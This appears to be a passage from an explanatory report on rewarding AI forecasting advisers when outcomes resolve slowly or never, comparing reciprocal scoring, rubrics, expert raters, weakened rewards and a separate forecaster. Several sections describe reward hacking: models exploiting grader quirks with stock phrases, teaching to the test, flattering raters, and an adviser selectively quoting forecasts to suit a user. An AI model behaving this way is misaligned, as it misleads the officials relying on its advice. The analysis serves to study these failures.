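Conditional trees would take much less work to build if language models could write informative questions. *CruxBench* tests whether they can. Dai and colleagues took 293 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, excluding sport, cryptocurrency and weather. They gave eight models up to ten news articles on each and asked for a smaller question that would resolve within a given 30-day period. Another model found the answer and the date it became known. Questions that could not be resolved, including vague ones, scored zero.

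Questions from the better models helped other forecasters predict the larger outcome. But even Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 only narrowly beat a baseline that used random timing. Prices are always moving, so even a randomly chosen moment yields some apparent information. The weaker models did no better than the baseline, within the margin of error. The models' scores correlated strongly with their general capability (0.90), so newer models may do better.

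Models do much better at writing questions that are merely valid. Bosse and colleagues asked an expert forecaster to check 100 questions their system had written, and 3 could not be resolved properly. From this they estimated a failure rate of about 4 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent for questions on Metaculus. The range of uncertainty is 1.1 to 8.4 per cent, so the system may be no better than Metaculus. In a separate check of 149 questions, outside forecasters accepted about 75 per cent, called 17 per cent trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8 per cent as flawed.

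Bosse and colleagues tested their own company's system, and none of these figures measures whether a question bears on a larger one. But they found that breaking a question into smaller ones improved forecasts, lowering the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. A smaller question can therefore help a forecaster even if nobody has measured its value of information.

*What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, a Good Judgment post that discusses results from April 2026, is more pessimistic. It claims that leading models still struggle to write clear, resolvable questions on complex topics. In the company's trials, models assumed that nonexistent data existed, wrote ambiguous resolution rules, and missed the political context that would make a question useful. The post gives no figures, and Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it sells forecasts by human superforecasters.

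Both accounts may be right. Bosse and colleagues filtered their system's questions heavily, and their earlier attempts without web research produced mistakes like those Good Judgment describes, such as asking whether a space mission would launch by the end of 2025 when its organisers had already moved it to 2026.

### Limits of better indicators

An indicator can lose its link to the outcome once people act on it. If the neighbour learns that calling up reservists will trigger sanctions, it may bring them to the border and call it a training exercise. A month without a call-up would then no longer be reassuring. The head of government could cause a similar problem by pressing the neighbour to send its reservists home while its regular troops stayed at the border. A varied cluster offers some protection because six signs are harder to disguise than one, though this is all an argument rather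 than a measured result.

Training can cause a milder version of the problem without anyone changing their behaviour. Good Judgment points out that developers now know which data series the ForecastBench test uses, and so have an incentive to "teach to the test". An adviser trained repeatedly on questions about call-ups might learn how one country's army announces them without becoming any better at judging whether it will invade.

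How much an indicator matters depends partly on how much hardship deterrence is worth, which better indicators cannot settle. Suppose a good cluster has narrowed the estimated effect of sanctions to a cut of between 15 and 35 percentage points in the risk of invasion. Of the two ministers in the earlier example, one needs a cut of at least 40 points to accept the loss of 20,000 jobs, and the other needs only 10. Narrowing the estimate further within that range would not change either minister's vote. A third minister, who would give up 80,000 jobs to prevent a certain invasion, needs a cut of at least 25 points. One more indicator could decide that minister's vote, so a single set of training weights can't suit all three.

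Clusters can help more with framing the problem. If an interviewer asks what would most change the risk of invasion, an interviewee may mention the river dispute, and a question about whether the two foreign ministers will discuss it by June could then earn a high weight. This requires an interviewee who knows about the dispute and a larger question about invasion. If the researchers had asked what would most change the chance of the sanctions bill passing, the dispute might never have come up.

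## Rewarding judgments that never resolve

Even the best indicators leave most of the sanctions advice without a reward. The five-year question about the defence budget (b) resolves too late, and the questions about the world without sanctions (c), the hardship worth bearing (d) and the framing (e) never resolve. Some proposed remedies replace the missing outcomes with somebody's judgment, and others reduce the influence of the outcomes that trainers can score.

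### Two teams that predict each other

Reciprocal scoring compares a forecast with those of other good forecasters instead of with an outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, recruit people with strong forecasting records, divide them into two teams that do not communicate, and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast. The prize shrinks with the squared distance from that median. If the other team's median is 30 per cent, a forecast of 40 per cent has a penalty of 0.01 and one of 60 per cent has a penalty of 0.09. The organisers can compute the score as soon as both teams have answered, even if the question will never resolve.

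This freedom lets them ask better questions about policies. A forecast of deaths "if the government requires masks" has the same flaw as the forecasts for the 200 border standoffs, because governments are more likely to require masks when an epidemic is bad. Karger and colleagues ask instead what would happen if the government adopted the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. They subtract this forecast from one made without that assumption. The head of government would ask how likely an invasion is as things stand, and how likely it would be if sanctions began tonight. The first forecast still includes some chance that the government imposes sanctions later, so the researchers suggest that organisers could also ask for a forecast that assumes no immediate sanctions.

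### Why honest reporting can pay

The score depends only on what other people say, so forecasters might agree on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if they all give the same figure for deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each answer is an equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by changing theirs alone.

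Now suppose that Anna always does the serious work, and that Bob and Charlie know at least one of the three does. If everyone who does the work expects to reach the same figure, and the prize is worth the effort, Bob and Charlie's best choice is to do it too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains this using the idea of a Schelling point, an answer that people settle on without communicating. If forecasters expect one another to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to choose.

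Karger and colleagues also give a more general model. A forecaster cares about the truth with strength α (alpha) and about the prize with strength π (pi). If she believes the true figure is T and expects the others to average M, her best report is

(αT + πM) / (α + π).

When she has no reason to think the others are mistaken, her best guess of their average is her own belief. T and M are then equal, and her best option is to report honestly.

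Reciprocal scoring penalises a lone dissenter even when she is right. Suppose a forecaster has reason to put the risk of invasion at 60 per cent but expects the others to say 10 per cent. If the prize matters to her four times as much as the truth, her best report is 20 per cent. Under a Brier score based on the real outcome, she would expect to do best by reporting 60 per cent.

The researchers' remedy for private information is large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. This works for a document that someone else could find, but it helps less when a person has read the same documents as everyone else and drawn a different conclusion.

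### What the experiments found

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues randomly divided 1,284 online participants into three groups and asked them to forecast ten outcomes for 30 June, such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the temperature in Sydney. One group competed for prizes for accuracy. Another competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and the third could win prizes only by lottery. The table shows each group's median error on a scale where 0 is the lottery group's average and lower is better. The last column covers forecasts of the whole range of possible values.

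| Group | Median error, central forecast | Median error, whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored on matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters (17 people) | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as outcome scoring on central forecasts (p = 0.40) and slightly worse on the whole range (p = 0.03). Both methods did better than the lottery.

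The test was easier than the intended use, however, because the superforecasters were competing for prizes for accuracy against real outcomes. The people who tried to match them therefore had a target already tied to the facts. When a question never resolves, each team can be scored only against the other's judgments.

A second study came closer to real policy advice. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks predicting American deaths from COVID-19, first as things stood and then under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020 (1 would mean identical rankings). They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths that year, more than 40,000.

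Later research supported some of these rankings, such as the low place of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. The evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy, was weaker. Karger and colleagues point out that their version of the order was stricter than most American ones.

The forecasts of total deaths show that agreement does not guarantee accuracy. The median forecast was about 280,000 deaths in 2020 and 110,000 in 2021. The real figures were just under 379,000 for 2020 and just under 317,000 for the first nine months of 2021. The estimated effects of the policies could still be right, since subtracting one forecast from another can cancel an error they share, but no outcome will show whether they are.

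Afterwards, 12 of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, and estimated the average difference at 15 per cent. This distortion is modest, but these forecasters had built reputations for accuracy, and a language model has no such reputation to protect.

### A quick question for every slow one

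In *Improving judgments of existential risk*, Tetlock and his co-authors suggest pairing every slow question with a reciprocal one, which they call shadowing. For the defence budget in (b), forecasters would predict whether the budget will have shrunk in five years and what the other team's median answer to that question will be. The second prediction can be scored within days, and the first provides a check five years later.

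Tetlock and his co-authors expect forecasts scored in this way to lose accuracy more slowly as the horizon grows, because people take more care over forecasts they will soon have to answer for. They plot hypothetical curves, using rates of decay they chose themselves, on which forecasts are most useful to policymakers at horizons of 20 to 40 years if accuracy fades slowly, and at 5 to 10 years if it fades quickly. The June 2021 experiment tested horizons of less than a month.

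Shadowing would be hard to use for training a language model. The COVID-19 tournament occupied two dozen skilled people for two weeks and covered 14 scenarios, whereas Turtel and colleagues trained their forecaster on 5,120 questions. Other models could replace the human panel, but this would weaken the safeguards against low-effort answers. Copies of the model in training could agree without communicating, for example by all answering 50 per cent to every question. A fixed panel of different models would prevent that, but the trained model would learn the panel's mistakes along with its knowledge.

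The same work proposes rewarding explanations by how much they improve the accuracy of other people's forecasts, scored against real outcomes. Suppose a reader is forecasting whether the two foreign ministers will meet by June, and moves from 20 to 50 per cent after learning about the water dispute. If the ministers meet, the reader's Brier score improves from 0.64 to 0.25 and the explanation earns 0.39. If they do not, the score worsens from 0.04 to 0.25 and the explanation loses 0.21. Mentioning the dispute earns a positive reward on average if the true chance of a meeting is above 35 per cent.

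This could reward part of the framing in (e), which hardly any other method connects to an outcome. But it works only if somebody has already asked a resolvable question that the dispute bears on. If the only question is whether parliament will pass the sanctions bill, an explanation of the dispute might earn no reward.

### Value judgments as guesses about other people

Teams could apply reciprocal scoring to (d) by predicting how many export jobs the other team would give up to prevent an otherwise certain invasion. The winning answer would be the other team's median, whether the minister asking would give up 50,000 or 200,000 jobs. An adviser trained on this reward would learn to report the values of a panel of forecasters, which a head of government might mistake for a judgment about what the country should do.

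The COVID-19 tournament largely avoided the problem because its questions were only about deaths. Closing schools also reduces students' education, which the forecasts of deaths did not cover.

Tetlock and his co-authors accept that rankings of policies will mix facts with values that are hard to separate. They suggest checking for this by presenting the same policy in two ways. A team might consider a $10 billion asteroid-monitoring system first as something the government already pays for, and then as one possible use of the money. If the system ranks higher when presented as already funded, the team is making a value judgment in favour of the status quo, not just estimating how many lives the system saves. The check can't show whether that judgment is right.

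### Grading against a rubric

A rubric is a list of written criteria. A grader, usually another language model, checks an answer against each one and adds up the points. A rubric for the sanctions advice might give three points for naming an alternative to sanctions, two for saying who would bear the hardship, two for stating how much hardship would make sanctions a bad choice, and one for clear writing. In principle, a rubric can cover every part of the advice.

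Zhang and colleagues count rubric and checklist rewards, which other researchers published in 2025, among the methods that depend on a learned grader. They say that training such a grader takes a lot of annotated data and often produces a poor signal, that running it takes extra computation, and that models learn to exploit superficial features that it scores highly. They did not test their own multiple-choice method against a rubric, so its gains don't show that rubrics work less well.

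Simple tricks can exploit a grader, as with the judge that apparently kept preferring very short answers. Under the sanctions rubric, an adviser could end every reply by saying that mediation, a summit or a treaty might also be worth considering. That sentence would earn three points, more than working out the threshold of 80,000 jobs, even if the adviser knew nothing about the case.

A general criterion is easy to satisfy with empty phrases. A more specific one, such as "mentions the water dispute", is harder to satisfy that way, but its author must already know about the dispute, so the reward can teach the adviser to find only what the author has found. Graders are also probably more reliable at checking whether an item is present than whether it is wise, so a rubric can bring the bias towards checkable things back into the parts of the advice that the rubric was meant to protect from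 it.

The points are value judgments too. Someone decided that naming an alternative is worth three points and explaining who suffers is worth two, and a head of government who cares mainly about the export regions might swap the two scores.

### Experts who judge only framing and values

Trainers could keep outcome scoring for the vote in parliament and ask experts, such as retired diplomats and economists, to judge only the passages on framing and values. An expert would recognise a treaty as a serious option even if the rubric's author had not thought of it. But this is approval training, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of that method, describes raters' feedback as noisy, subjective and different from one person to the next.

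The standard way to learn from raters' preferences is to fit a single score to each answer. In the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which Liu and colleagues describe, the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference between the two scores. When raters disagree about values, a single score has to average over them. The invented example below shows how much two equally large groups of experts value each of three replies.

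| Reply | Value to supporters of sanctions | Value to opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Impose sanctions | 2 | 0 |
| There are good arguments on both sides | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Do not impose sanctions | 0 | 2 |

Supporters of sanctions choose the balanced reply over "impose sanctions" 38 per cent of the time, and opponents do so 82 per cent of the time. Together they choose it in 60 per cent of comparisons, and the same is true when the alternative is "do not impose sanctions". Training would therefore favour the balanced reply, although neither group likes it best and it takes no position.

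The experts could correct this if they valued replies that commit to a position. Suppose both groups gave 1.8 to a reply that recommended sanctions if preventing an invasion is worth more than 80,000 jobs. That reply would beat the balanced one in 57 per cent of comparisons. A trial would be needed to find out whether real experts would reward such an answer.

Using experts as raters does not remove the adviser's incentive to please them, either. A retired general can spot a false claim about the neighbour's army, but has no special knowledge of how much hardship is worth bearing, and may give higher marks to advice that fits their own politics. Using raters' approval to reward only framing and values keeps flattery out of the forecasts, but leaves it in the passages where no later event will expose it.

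### Weakening the reward

Another remedy is to reward the forecasts less. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) takes this idea from the economics of employment contracts. Holmström and Milgrom proposed a fixed salary for the teacher with a bonus for test scores. A repair shop has a similar problem when it pays mechanics for each completed repair, which encourages them to tell customers that sound cars need work.

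Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to a self-driving car. Trainers can easily reward a quick arrival but can't easily reward making room for other drivers. The trainers may do better to reward speed less than they would if speed were all that mattered. In some cases, it is best to leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward altogether.

The multitask example of forecasts and framing is such a case. The best reward weight on forecasts is zero if the two skills do not overlap, but if they overlap a lot, the full reward gives nearly the best possible advice. How far to weaken the reward therefore depends on the overlap, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make a theoretical argument without measurements.

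Developers can already weaken a reward's effect by penalising the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. Liu and colleagues describe such a penalty, with a strength τ (tau). In the idealised account of training by Shapira and colleagues, τ takes the place of 1/β, so a reward advantage of d multiplies the odds of a behaviour by e^(d/τ). Suppose leaving out the water dispute raises the reward by 0.2 because it makes room for more analysis of the vote, and checking the latest party statements before forecasting the vote also raises it by 0.2.

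| Share of replies that | Before training | Weak penalty (τ = 0.1) | Strong penalty (τ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mention the water dispute | 30% | 5% | 22% |
| check the latest party statements | 50% | 88% | 60% |

The strong penalty preserves most mentions of the dispute but removes most of the improvement in forecasting. It can't separate the two habits because they change the reward by the same amount.

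A fixed salary also works partly because teachers have their own reasons to teach well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that human workers bring their own goals to a job, whereas an AI system's goals come from its designers. An AI adviser with a weak outcome reward falls back on the habits it learned in earlier training, which may include flattery if that training rewarded approval.

### Keeping the forecaster separate

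Trainers could also leave the adviser out of outcome-scored training and give it a forecasting model to consult. While writing the page, the adviser would send the forecaster a question, such as whether parliament will pass the bill by the end of next month, and receive a probability. The outcome reward would change only the forecaster's parameters, so it could not worsen the adviser's passages on hardship or the treaty. The forecaster would not be rewarded for choosing easy claims, because others would set its questions. The forecaster that Chandak and colleagues released could be used for this.

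Separation does not improve the parts it protects. An adviser that flattered users or hedged on values before would still do so, and it might report the forecaster's answers selectively. If the user favours sanctions, it could quote the 72 per cent chance that the bill will pass and leave out a high chance of retaliation. A log of every question and answer, open to the head of government, would expose the omission, but it would not reveal questions the adviser did not ask.

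The forecaster can also mislead an honest adviser. If the adviser requests the probability of an invasion with and without sanctions, a forecaster trained on real cases might give 25 and 16 per cent, as in the example of the 200 standoffs. The adviser could then conclude that sanctions make war more likely, even though both models had followed every rule their training enforced.

The arrangement also works only while developers keep the rewards separate. If they later train the adviser on the accuracy of the forecasts in its finished pages, training will again favor filling those pages with safe claims.

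### The five remedies on the sanctions question

| Remedy | Parts of the advice it reaches | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal scoring | (b) and (c); (d) only as a forecast of opinion; (e) if a panel member raises it | Penalises correct dissent and needs skilled panels |
| Rubric rewards | All five in principle, but only as far as the criteria go | Encourages stock phrases and fixes the author's priorities |
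| Expert approval | (d) and (e) | Brings back flattery and favours hedging |
| Weaker outcome reward | Protects (c), (d) and (e) without improving them | Worse forecasts of (a) |
| Separate forecaster | Improves (a) and leaves the rest as it was | The adviser's choice of questions goes unchecked |

Some of these combine well. A separate forecaster, with reciprocal scoring for its slow and hypothetical questions, could cover (a), (b) and (c). Using reciprocal scoring for the questions about immediate sanctions would also avoid the misleading comparison of 25 and 16 per cent. The adviser could then turn the forecasts into a threshold for (d) and leave the choice to the head of government, so the adviser would not need to be rewarded for having the right values.

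The framing in (e) is harder to cover. Rubrics and expert approval can reward it directly, but a rubric rewards only what its author anticipated, and experts reward only what they recognise as sensible. Either method would probably reward a treaty that diplomats already discuss. An idea that the experts wrongly dismissed would score poorly, as the lone dissenter does under reciprocal scoring.
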